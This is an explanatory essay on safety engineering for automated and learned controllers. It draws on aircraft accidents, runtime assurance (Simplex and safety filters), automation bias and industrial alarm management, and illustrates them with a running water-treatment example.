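On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed in a field about 1.5 km short of a runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The official account is the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010).

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground with radio waves. The autothrottle, which sets engine thrust, used the left one and would switch to the right one only if the system detected an error in the left. During the approach, the left altimeter read -8 feet, which the system accepted as valid. The autothrottle therefore entered a mode meant for the last moments of a landing, normally below 27 feet, and cut the thrust to idle. The autopilot, which was using the correct height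 from the right altimeter, kept the aircraft on its descent path by raising the nose as the speed fell.

| Time | Height (feet) | What happened | What the crew could see or feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 10:24:23 | 2,000 | Thrust went to idle | "RETARD" on both main displays; -8 feet on the captain's |
| 10:25:23 | 750 | Speed fell below the selected 144 knots | Falling airspeed, then a flashing frame around it at 126 knots |
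| 10:25:47 | 460 | Aircraft approached a stall, in which the wings lose most of their lift | Stick shaker (vibrating control columns) |
| 10:25:56 | About 350 | Crew selected full thrust | Aircraft already stalled |
| 10:26:02 | Ground | Recording ended | |

The crew had some evidence of the fault. The first officer's display showed the correct height and disagreed with the other display, and within half a minute of the loss of thrust a third pilot, who was observing, remarked that a radio altimeter had failed. But the crew did not know that this altimeter controlled the engines, and the Board concludes that they could not have known, because neither their in-flight manuals nor their training explained it. *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (Dekker, 2009), written for the Board, treats the crash as an "automation surprise", meaning that the automation did something its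 users did not expect.

The stick shaker started more than 80 seconds after the loss of thrust, but for most of the first minute the aircraft was flying faster than the crew had selected, so low thrust looked right. The waterworks' first three dose increases look right for the same reason. The aircraft's speed stayed below the selected value for only 24 seconds before the stick shaker started, and the aircraft crashed about 15 seconds later.

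The Board also faults the crew for not monitoring the speed and for continuing an approach that their airline's rules required them to abandon at 1,000 feet. A correct and immediate response to the stick shaker would still have saved the aircraft. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over at that moment and the autothrottle, which was still on, pulled them back.

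Boeing estimated that in 2008 the same aircraft family had 2,075 incidents in which a radio altimeter did not work or the display showed an error message, and 456 in which an altimeter gave a false height with no warning. On those figures, the built-in check missed about 18 per cent of the faults.

Comparing the two altimeters was an obvious remedy. From 2006, Boeing installed software in new aircraft that allowed the landing mode only if the two heights differed by no more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not run this software. In later tests, the comparison did not always prevent the unwanted mode. A check on inputs is also useless if the next program ignores the result, and in the same tests the newer autothrottle acted on heights already marked as not computed, contrary to its design.

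The fault had also been visible in stored data for months. The aircraft's recordings contained 148 false heights over 1,143 flights, but pilots had reported only a few of them. Boeing had reviewed similar events in 2004 and decided they were not a safety problem, partly because pilots had enough warnings to intervene. The Board thinks Boeing should have reached the opposite conclusion.

### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

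Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, traces the crash to a sensor that measures the angle of attack, the angle at which air meets the wing. A high value means the aircraft is close to stalling.

The original left sensor had an intermittent broken circuit, and the aircraft's computers reported its signal as out of range. Flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display, so everyone could tell that something was wrong. The day before the crash, an engineer fitted a replacement that read about 21 degrees too high. Its values were wrong but possible, so a range check would not catch them. The installation test should have caught the error, but the engineer did not record the test values, and KNKT found that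 photographs offered as evidence of the test showed a different aircraft.

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software on the 737 MAX, pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It acted when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. If a pilot countered it with the electric trim switches, it could act again five seconds later. Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, and two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to the full nose-down position.

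On flight 610, the stick shaker started on the captain's side as the nose lifted off the runway. Warnings soon followed that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The first automatic nose-down movement came just under two minutes after the aircraft became airborne. MCAS acted more than 20 times in the last six and a half minutes, and the captain kept countering it. He then handed control to the first officer without explaining how much correction the aircraft needed, and the recording ended about a minute later.

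The crew never saw an angle of attack or a warning that the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show this warning when the values differed by 10 degrees for 10 seconds. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which about 20 per cent of airlines had bought, but not Lion Air. The pilots' manuals and training did not mention MCAS. A checklist called for the pilots to compare their airspeeds and distrust a difference of more than 20 knots, but the difference was about 15. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the altitude on the controller's radar came from the aircraft itself, so it was not independent evidence.

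The missing warning might have been most useful to maintenance staff. The previous crew had met the same fault the evening before and landed safely, but they reported only the symptoms on their displays. KNKT thinks that with the warning they would most likely have reported a sensor disagreement too, and that the repair procedure for it would have exposed the false values. Maintenance staff would then have had the night to fix the fault, which the next crew could not diagnose during their flight.

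Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. The captain of flight 610 pulled back on the control column in less than two, but he was reacting to the column's force rather than diagnosing the problem. The crew of the previous flight, helped by a third pilot, took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the remedy, which was to switch off the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew of flight 610 had more than nine minutes from the first automatic nose-down movement and never found it. Boeing's three seconds therefore covered the pilots' action but omitted most of the diagnosis time that the time condition includes.

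Boeing rated a false MCAS activation as a "major" hazard, which did not require a second sensor. KNKT argues that Boeing should have used the next category up, which permits one failure per ten million flight hours. It estimates the actual rate at about one per million hours, based on a single failure in the young fleet. Across all 737s, Boeing counted 25 false stick-shaker events, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per ten million hours. The exact rate is therefore uncertain, but comparing the two sensors already on the aircraft would have been justified whatever the rate.

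A similar failure followed within five months. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2019), the recorded angle of attack became wrong shortly after take-off, and the left stick shaker ran until near the end. Ethiopia's transport minister, quoted in Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737 8* (2022), said the false data repeatedly triggered MCAS until the pilot lost control.

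Investigators disagree about why the sensor failed and how much the crew contributed. The US NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and complained that Ethiopia's final report omitted its evidence. It also pointed out that Boeing had sent operators information about MCAS four months before this crash. France's BEA (2023) accepted the final report's account of MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did before MCAS activated. The cause of the sensor's failure matters less for input checking, because a bird strike and a badly calibrated replacement had the same effect on MCAS, and comparing the two sensors could have revealed either fault.

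### Data unlike the training data

The autothrottle and MCAS followed fixed rules written by engineers, so the accidents do not show how often learned models make mistakes. However, a learned controller that accepts a false reading can also produce a dangerous command while working as designed. An engineer could see from the autothrottle's rule that a height reading below 27 feet would cut the thrust, but has to test a learned model with false values to find out which ones lead to dangerous commands.

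Even when every reading is accurate, a learned model may also face conditions unlike anything in its training data, which no sensor test can detect. Engineers usually describe the training data statistically, measure how far each new set of readings lies from it, and set an alert for distances beyond a chosen threshold. At the waterworks, a storm might bring cloudier water than any in the plant's records. A combination of readings can also be unfamiliar, such as very clear water that consumes a lot of chlorine, even if each value is common by itself.

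This test would probably miss the stuck sensor at first, because the records already contain days when dirty water brought the residual down to 0.2 mg/L. It can also miss the drift caused by a new source of raw water, since each reading may still resemble earlier ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the loop's 1,440 daily decisions would give the operator about 14 false alerts a day.

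Recent work on insulin delivery shows how hard it is to measure such a detector's performance. *Detection of Deployment Operational Deviations* (Ngabonziza, Banerjee and Gupta, 2026) studies controllers that read a glucose sensor and set an insulin pump for people with type 1 diabetes. The user has to tell the controller about meals. If she forgets, the glucose reading is still correct and the software still works, but the system is operating in a way its designers did not intend. A pump or controller failure can also leave a meal without insulin, so an alert does not establish the cause.

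One detector converts the relation between glucose and insulin over time into a greyscale image, and a classifier then decides whether the image shows an unannounced meal. The data came from an earlier study of stress in 14 patients, of whom 12 completed it and only five had enough recorded snacks without an insulin dose. Images of meals came from 30 minutes before a snack to two hours after it, and images of ordinary operation came from the next two and a half hours.

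The five patients supplied 1,555 images of each kind, but these came from only 55 snacks. Images from the same snack are not independent evidence, so the number of snacks limits how precisely any error rate can be estimated. Even if a detector caught all 55, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The method also uses a separate set of images for each patient, and one patient had only seven snacks. A detector that caught all seven could still miss about a third of that patient's unannounced meals. Ngabonziza and colleagues acknowledge that personal models may also need frequent updating and can fail when the user does something unexpected.

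## Limiting what the model can make the machinery do

If engineers limit in advance what any command can do, they can prevent much of the harm from a false reading that passes every test. These limits also keep people in charge of actions that nobody has time to review.

### Command limits, rate limits and interlocks

The simplest limit is a cap. Suppose the controller of the waterworks' dosing pump limits the dose to 2.5 mg/L. If the chlorine sensor is stuck at 0.2 mg/L, the dose reaches the cap at minute 10 and stays there, holding the residual at 1.5 mg/L. That is three times the target but below the plant's limit of 2 mg/L, so the cap prevents an overdose even if nobody intervenes in time.

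The same cap does harm when the water really needs more chlorine.

| Situation | Chlorine consumed (mg/L) | Final dose (mg/L) | True residual (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor stuck, usual water | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Sensor stuck, very clean water | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Sensor working, dirtier water | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Sensor working, much dirtier water | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor working, extremely dirty water | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

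Reaching the cap must therefore also alert the operator. Suppose chlorine consumption jumps from 1.0 to 2.5 mg/L. The dose reaches the cap at minute 10, the operator needs 15 minutes to respond, and water without chlorine starts to leave the tank at minute 30. That leaves her five minutes to divert it. A low-chlorine alarm would give her more time, provided the sensor works. She can then test the water by hand just after mixing. A reading of 1.5 mg/L means the sensor is wrong, and zero means consumption really has risen.

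The pump also needs a minimum dose, in case the sensor sticks at a high value. A minimum of 1.2 mg/L would leave a residual of 0.2 mg/L in the usual water. It would leave none on the day of dirty water, so the system should also call the operator when the dose falls to the minimum.

Small commands can add up, as MCAS's did, so limiting the size of each one is not enough. A rate limit restricts how fast they add up. If the pump accepted an increase of 0.1 mg/L only once every five minutes, the stuck sensor would take 75 minutes instead of 15 to bring the residual to 2 mg/L. An alarm at a dose of 1.9 mg/L would sound at minute 20, and the operator would act at minute 35, when the residual was about 1.2 mg/L. She could then prevent the overdose herself, which she cannot do at the normal rate. The limit would also slow the response to real changes. On the day of dirty water, the residual would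 take 15 minutes instead of three to return to its target.

An interlock blocks an action while a specified condition holds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a lift whose doors cannot open while it is moving. At the waterworks, an interlock could stop the dosing pump whenever the water stops flowing, so that concentrated chlorine does not collect in the pipe.

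All these limits belong in the pump's own controller. If they were part of the model's software, an update or a programming error could remove them.

### Separate safety systems and emergency stops

A cap on commands is useless if the pump jams at full speed and stops responding to them. A safety instrumented system covers such failures with its own sensor, logic and actuator, and standards grade these systems by how reliably they act when needed. Engineers at the waterworks could put a second chlorine sensor on its own sample pipe and wire it to a relay that closes a valve on the chlorine line when the residual reaches 1.8 mg/L. This system shares no parts with the model's loop, so a fault in the model, the plant's network or the pump cannot disable it. It is also simple enough to analyse thoroughly. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum emphasise reduced complexity as the benefit of this separation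 in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

Closing the chlorine valve creates a new danger, because water without chlorine enters the tank and will leave it 30 minutes later. If the operator takes 15 minutes to restore dosing by hand, 250 m³ of this water will be in the tank and she will have to divert it. A better design would also start a small standby pump at a fixed dose.

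An emergency stop lets a person trigger protection directly. The button should cut the power or close the valve without relying on the model's software, which may have failed. Releasing the button should not restart the machine. The waterworks needs separate buttons for disconnecting the model and stopping the pump. With the model disconnected, the pump can continue at a fixed dose while the operator investigates. If she stops the pump, she has 30 minutes before customers receive water without chlorine.

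### Handing control to a simpler controller

A fixed limit has to suit every condition the plant might meet, so it is often looser or tighter than current conditions require. Runtime assurance instead checks the state of the process continuously and intervenes only when necessary. In the Simplex architecture, its best-known form, the process normally runs under a complex controller that nobody can fully verify. A simple, verified controller serves as a backup, and a monitor switches control between the two.

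In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program is allowed to rearrange the items but not alter them, and a short check tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead, so the answer is correct whatever the fast program does.

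Commands to machinery are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether a command is correct. Sha argues that a command need not be correct, as long as the simple controller could still recover the process afterwards. He cites the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the simple controller need not provide functions equivalent to those of the sophisticated one, since it only has to maintain or recover safety.

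The switching rule can be written in symbols. Let *A* be the set of acceptable states of the process, and let *S* be the states from which the simple controller can keep the process within *A* from then on. Let *x* be the present state and *d* the time needed to detect a problem and complete the switch. *R(x, d)* is the set of every state the process could reach within that time. The model keeps control only while

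*R(x, d) ⊆ S,*

which means that every reachable state lies inside *S*. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.

*S* is usually smaller than *A*. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no controller can prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its simple controller can only brake, at 8 m/s². It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the switch takes half a second, the car covers another 10 metres first, so the monitor must act at least 35 metres from the wall. If the model could also accelerate at 2 m/s² during that half second, the distance grows to about 38 metres. The rule has to cover every reachable state because the model may not behave well before the switch is complete.

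*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the check as a test of whether the complex controller can safely run for one more control interval. If the process could enter an inadmissible state during that interval or after the simple controller then takes over, the complex controller has to give up control now.

Engineers can calculate *S* in advance, which leaves little for the monitor to compute but becomes intractable for complicated machines. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the simple controller's recovery each time. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this handles changing surroundings better, but the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it extends.

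At the waterworks, the simple controller could be a fixed dose of 1.5 mg/L. Suppose switching to it takes a minute, during which the model can add 0.1 mg/L and consumption can fall by at most 0.3 mg/L. The residual could then rise by 0.4 mg/L. To prevent overdosing, the plant must therefore take control from the model once the residual exceeds 1.6 mg/L. The fixed dose can never produce a residual above 1.5 mg/L, however clean the water is. But it can't prevent underdosing once consumption reaches 1.5 mg/L, because no chlorine is left, so the plant must then also call the operator.

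The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, as his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

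### Fallback and override

A plant needs a simpler controller, manual operation or a safe state to fall back on when its model seems unreliable. Both the monitor and the operator on duty should be able to trigger the fallback, and the operator should not need permission, because a needless switch to fixed dosing does little harm. Returning control to the model is riskier, and at the waterworks it requires a person's approval.

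Overriding a limit is also riskier than overriding the model. If the operator could raise the 2.5 mg/L cap with one click, she might do so whenever it caused an alarm, including when the sensor was stuck. The plant could require her to test the water by hand before raising the cap.

Auto GCAS gives the pilot more freedom than this, because the pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one or turn the system off. Its developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot above preventing collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, so it has to intervene rarely enough that they leave it on. From test flights, the developers concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

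CISA and its partner agencies advise operators of industrial plants to set thresholds at which a plant reverts from AI to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend that safety and incident procedures explain how staff can bypass or replace the AI. Both recommendations depend on the plant being able to run without its model, which managers can test by switching the model off on a quiet day. The waterworks can run this way if the operator has a hand test, a manual setting on the pump and recent practice in using them, but not if the old control panel is gone or the manual display shows only values that the model's software has processed.

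The handover itself can disturb a process. Suppose the dose is 2.5 mg/L when fixed dosing takes over. An immediate drop to 1.5 mg/L is right if the sensor was stuck, but it leaves no chlorine in the water if the water really was consuming 2.0 mg/L. Unless the operator knows which is true, the new controller should start from the present dose and change it gradually while the operator tests the water.

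*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) gives pacemakers as an example of devices that are sensitive to small changes in control. It proposes blending the two controllers' commands:

*command = w × complex controller's command + (1 − w) × simple controller's command.*

As *w* falls from 1 to 0, control passes smoothly from the model. With *w* at 0.5, the waterworks' dose would be 2.0 mg/L. But the model keeps part of the control until *w* reaches zero, so the time *d* in the switching rule has to include the whole blending period, and a gradual handover has to begin earlier than an abrupt one.

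Control can also jump back and forth if the model regains it as soon as the danger has passed. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used two thresholds to prevent this on a motor-driven pendulum that balances upright. Their instability index was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which recovery was certain. The simple controller took over at 1 and gave control back only when the index had fallen to 0.1.

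Stopping is a natural fallback for a ground robot, but not for every machine. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a safe circling path for an aeroplane and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. The waterworks has to keep adding chlorine, and a data centre has to keep cooling its computers. For such processes, engineers have to design and test a fallback that can run until the repair is finished.

### Tests with learned controllers and filters

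Recent experiments use a variant called a safety filter, which changes an unsafe command as little as possible instead of switching controllers. Many of these filters are themselves learned, so their boundary between safe and unsafe is an estimate.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares an estimated boundary with a known one in experiments on simulated vehicles that learned by trial and error. A filter that checked whether the vehicle could still stop safely allowed no violations. A filter with a learned boundary significantly reduced violations during training but gave no guarantee. The first filter relied on the fact that a stopped vehicle is known to be safe, whereas the waterworks has no state known to be safe. The boundary could not be computed exactly because the method for doing so handles at most six continuous variables, and these tasks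 had more than 40.

A learned filter did better in *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which added noise to the commands of a conventional controller. Without noise, the controller stayed within its limits unaided. As the noise grew, the unfiltered controller's violations became more severe, while the filtered system had none. At high noise, a conventional filter based on a model of the process could not find any safe command. When there was no danger, the learned filter barely changed the commands.

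The loss of performance is clearer for a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without touching a protected area around a person. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that with a learned filter, the robot kept 97 per cent of the task score it achieved without one. Its safety rate was 99.95 per cent, which means about one case in 2,000 still failed. The paper states that its mathematical guarantee assumes a perfect filter and does not extend to the learned one. If no safe action remains, a case the switching rule does not cover, the filter looks for the action with the least predicted harm. When the researchers pushed the robot hard, it gave up its balance and fell away from the person.

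Nesti and colleagues tested physical machines, including the pendulum and a rover with a top speed of about 3 metres per second. A neural network steered the rover along a corridor. As the rover neared an obstacle, the safe controller capped its speed at 1.5 and then 1 metre per second, then stopped it until a person acknowledged the stop. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the stop began within the 100 milliseconds between sensor readings. When they simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the caps limited the rover's speed near the walls and it still finished the course. The safety zones at its sides had to be small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in the two-metre-wide corridor.

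These demonstrations did not report violation rates with and without protection. The pendulum also shows how practical constraints can weaken the switching rule. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires the monitor to predict the next state, but theirs checked only the present one, partly because time was short. In the slowest cycle they measured, the neural network took 3.98 of the available 4 milliseconds to return a command. They never saw the omission cause a failure, and their estimate of the safe region was cautious. The evidence for very low failure rates still comes from simulations, which test a filter only against the disturbances that researchers thought to include.

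### When the limit itself relies on a false reading

The main objection to all these methods is that a limit is only as reliable as the sensors and process model it depends on. The waterworks' monitor takes control from the model when the residual exceeds 1.6 mg/L. If the monitor reads the stuck sensor, it never intervenes, even if the true residual is 5 mg/L, because it applies a correct switching rule to a false reading. Hobbs and colleagues accept that safety guarantees become invalid when the real system differs significantly from its mathematical model.

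The original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* adds that this protection requires the simple controller and the monitor to run correctly in every cycle. Duplicating them may not help, because copies can share the same design fault (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026).

Even a cap can depend on a sensor, because the pump's controller delivers 2.5 mg/L by multiplying that dose by the measured flow. Suppose the flow meter shows 1,000 m³/h when only 500 m³/h is passing, and the chlorine sensor is stuck as well. The pump then adds 2.5 kg of chlorine an hour to half the expected water, so the true dose is 5 mg/L and the residual is 4 mg/L.

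Engineers can answer much of this objection by enforcing the limits with different sensors and hardware from those the model uses. A monitor with its own chlorine sensor would catch the stuck sensor. *S3A* (2012) describes a version of Simplex that puts the simple controller and the switch on separate hardware, so that a fault or malware in the main computer cannot reach them. Margins can absorb smaller errors. If the monitor's sensor could be wrong by 0.2 mg/L, the monitor should take over at a reading of 1.4 mg/L instead of 1.6.

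A limit also rests on fewer assumptions than the model does. The waterworks' engineers can list and test each assumption behind the cap, such as a working flow meter and a chlorine consumption of at least 0.5 mg/L, but they cannot do the same for every relationship in a learned model's parameters. This is a good reason to rely on the cap more than on the model, but the cap protects only against the dangers the engineers anticipated. No chlorine limit would protect customers from a contaminant that chlorine does not remove, so the plant still needs people who can notice that something is wrong with the water.

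## Making the supervisor's job possible, and testing it

An operator who supervises automatic dosing has to pay attention while almost nothing happens, know what the system should be doing, and be ready to dose by hand at short notice. Automation makes all of this harder because it removes most of the work that kept people prepared.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic account of this difficulty comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about process plants and flight decks. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

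1. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable.
2. They leave the operators whatever they can't work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the automation and taking over if it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill, knowledge of the process and a picture of its present state. People acquire and keep all three by controlling the process themselves.
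4. Automation removes that practice.
5. Operators are therefore least prepared when a fault has made the process unusually hard to control.

In her words, the operator is left with "a task which is only possible for someone who is in on-line control".

The third step matters most. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments and it settles smoothly, while under a novice it swings around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a novice again. If the process starts to swing after she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the fault or her own control is causing it. Bainbridge also observes that operators who run a plant by hand may arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it is doing. The waterworks operator who answers an alarm at minute 10 has no such preparation, so she will spend some of her 15 minutes finding out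 what happened before it sounded.

Bainbridge calls the human monitor's task impossible. A plant installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so nobody can check each decision in real time. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgment was not good enough to make them, she sees no basis for trusting it to assess them.

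Bainbridge's point is too strong for the waterworks. Checking a result can be much easier than producing it, as with Sha's sorted list, and an operator with a hand test can measure the residual without repeating the model's calculation. The point holds better where no independent test exists or where the test result arrives too late to use.

She also points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, so making operators keep a log does not guarantee their attention. The operator who typed chlorine readings into the advisory program was therefore a less dependable check than she seemed. The operator was probably more likely to notice an odd value when she also had to use it to choose a dose.

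Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. She says the system should shut down automatically where doing so is simple and cheap. Automation should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault hides it, as the waterworks' loop hides a slowly drifting sensor. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators rarely intervene.

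*The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends the argument to the remedies. Training, procedures and design often treat variation in how people work as a liability, yet few of them would succeed if people did not adapt them to circumstances. If a waterworks procedure required the operator to raise the dose whenever the chlorine reading was low, she would repeat the model's mistake with the stuck sensor.

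### Evidence on attention, trust and skill

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She relied on Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, in which participants watched a pointer step round a blank dial once a second and pressed a key when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15 per cent of these jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter in the second, then got only slightly worse over the rest of the two-hour session.

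Attention therefore declined early but did not collapse. But Mackworth's double jumps came about a dozen times every half-hour, whereas a waterworks sensor might stick once a year, so his results probably overstate how well people would detect a fault after waiting months for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) still lists limited vigilance among the obstacles to oversight, citing Klein and Feltmate's 2025 review of 75 years of research.

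An alarm or automated adviser reduces the need to watch, but people may then stop checking for themselves. Because of this automation bias, they may miss a problem that the system did not report, or follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both errors in a simulated flight task with 80 students. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students with gauges alone. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

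Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by an automated system's wrong suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), who ran the experiment, reported that the least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

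Explanations can make this worse. EDPS also cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. A waterworks display that gave "chlorine is low" as the reason for a dose increase would be just as easy to accept, and would mislead the operator if the sensor was stuck.

How much the machine does also matters. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation. They counted automation as higher in degree if it covered later stages, such as choosing an action, or did more within a stage.

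| Outcome | Effect of a higher degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance when the automation works | Better |
| Workload when the automation works | Lower, though the pattern is weaker |
| Performance when the automation fails | Worse |
| Awareness of the situation | Worse |

The losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. At the waterworks, a program that estimates how much chlorine the water consumes would therefore carry less risk than one that recommends a dose. Onnasch and colleagues summarised only the direction and statistical significance of the effects, so a plant cannot use their results to predict how much slower its operators would become.

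Computer assistance can help even skilled people. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She infers that assistance is most useful when workload is high. An operator with one chlorine pump may therefore gain less from automation than an operator with fifty.

Recent evidence on skill comes mostly from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, cited in Gaube and colleagues) studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the fall.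 The result still fits Bainbridge's concern that skilled people may get worse at a task once a machine does part of it.

### Alarm rates and the Milford Haven refinery

Since people cannot watch continuously, instruments have to alert them. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), following industry guidance, defines an alarm as an indication of a problem that requires the operator to act, so a message that needs no action belongs in a log.

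EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published guidelines on alarm rates in 1999 and the fourth edition of its guide in 2024 (EEMUA, 2024). According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, plants often copy their targets from this guide and two related standards, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682. The table gives the 1999 figures as reported in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*.

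| Situation | Alarms in ten minutes | EEMUA's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Fewer than 1 | The goal |
| Normal operation | 2 | Manageable |
| Normal operation | 5 | Probably too demanding |
| First ten minutes after an upset | Fewer than 10 | Manageable |
| First ten minutes after an upset | More than 20 | Hard to cope with |

Alarm rates in real control rooms often exceed the goal. A survey of 37 operator consoles found an average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, and an HSE study found five. Under IChemE's definition, an alarm flood starts when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage, for example more than ten in ten minutes, and ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

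The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 shows how severe an alarm flood can be. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A control valve was shut although the control system showed it as open, so liquid could not leave a vessel that pumps were still filling. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons eventually escaped and ignited, injuring 26 people. According to HSE's investigation report, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or about 125 per operator in ten minutes, six times the rate that EEMUA later called hard to cope with.

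They could not use priorities to choose, because 87 per cent of the alarms had high priority. According to a copy of the Chemical Engineering article hosted by Emerson, a supplier of control systems, the usual target is about 5 per cent, and a plant should act if the share exceeds 15 per cent. The targets also include no chattering alarms, which repeatedly switch on and off, and fewer than five stale alarms, which stay on for more than a day.

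Alarms were only part of what went wrong. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. The control-room graphics gave no adequate overview of the process. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to think, but their screens would still have shown a closed valve as open.

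One fault can set off several alarms, even at the waterworks. The stuck chlorine sensor could trigger the comparison alarm at minute 2, a frozen-reading alarm soon afterwards, and both the dose alarm and the cap alert at minute 10. The software should combine these into one message that lists the likely causes and the individual alarms.

### When nearly every alarm is false

An alarm system can be very accurate and still be wrong almost every time it sounds. Take a plant, larger than the waterworks, whose software makes 10,000 sensor checks a day. One of them meets a real fault. The software detects 99 per cent of faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy readings:

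*true alarms = 1 × 0.99 ≈ 1 a day*

*false alarms = 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 a day*

The operator gets about 101 alarms a day, or one every 14 minutes, and about 100 of them are false. This is the base-rate problem. Healthy readings are so much more common than faults that a small error rate among them produces more alarms than all the faults do.

This plant would meet EEMUA's goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes. Alarm-rate targets cover only how often operators are interrupted, so a plant also needs to record how many alarms turn out to be true. At the waterworks operator's 15 minutes per alarm, investigating a day's alarms would take more than 25 hours. An operator who dismissed them all would be right 99 per cent of the time, so it is easy to see how people learn to dismiss them.

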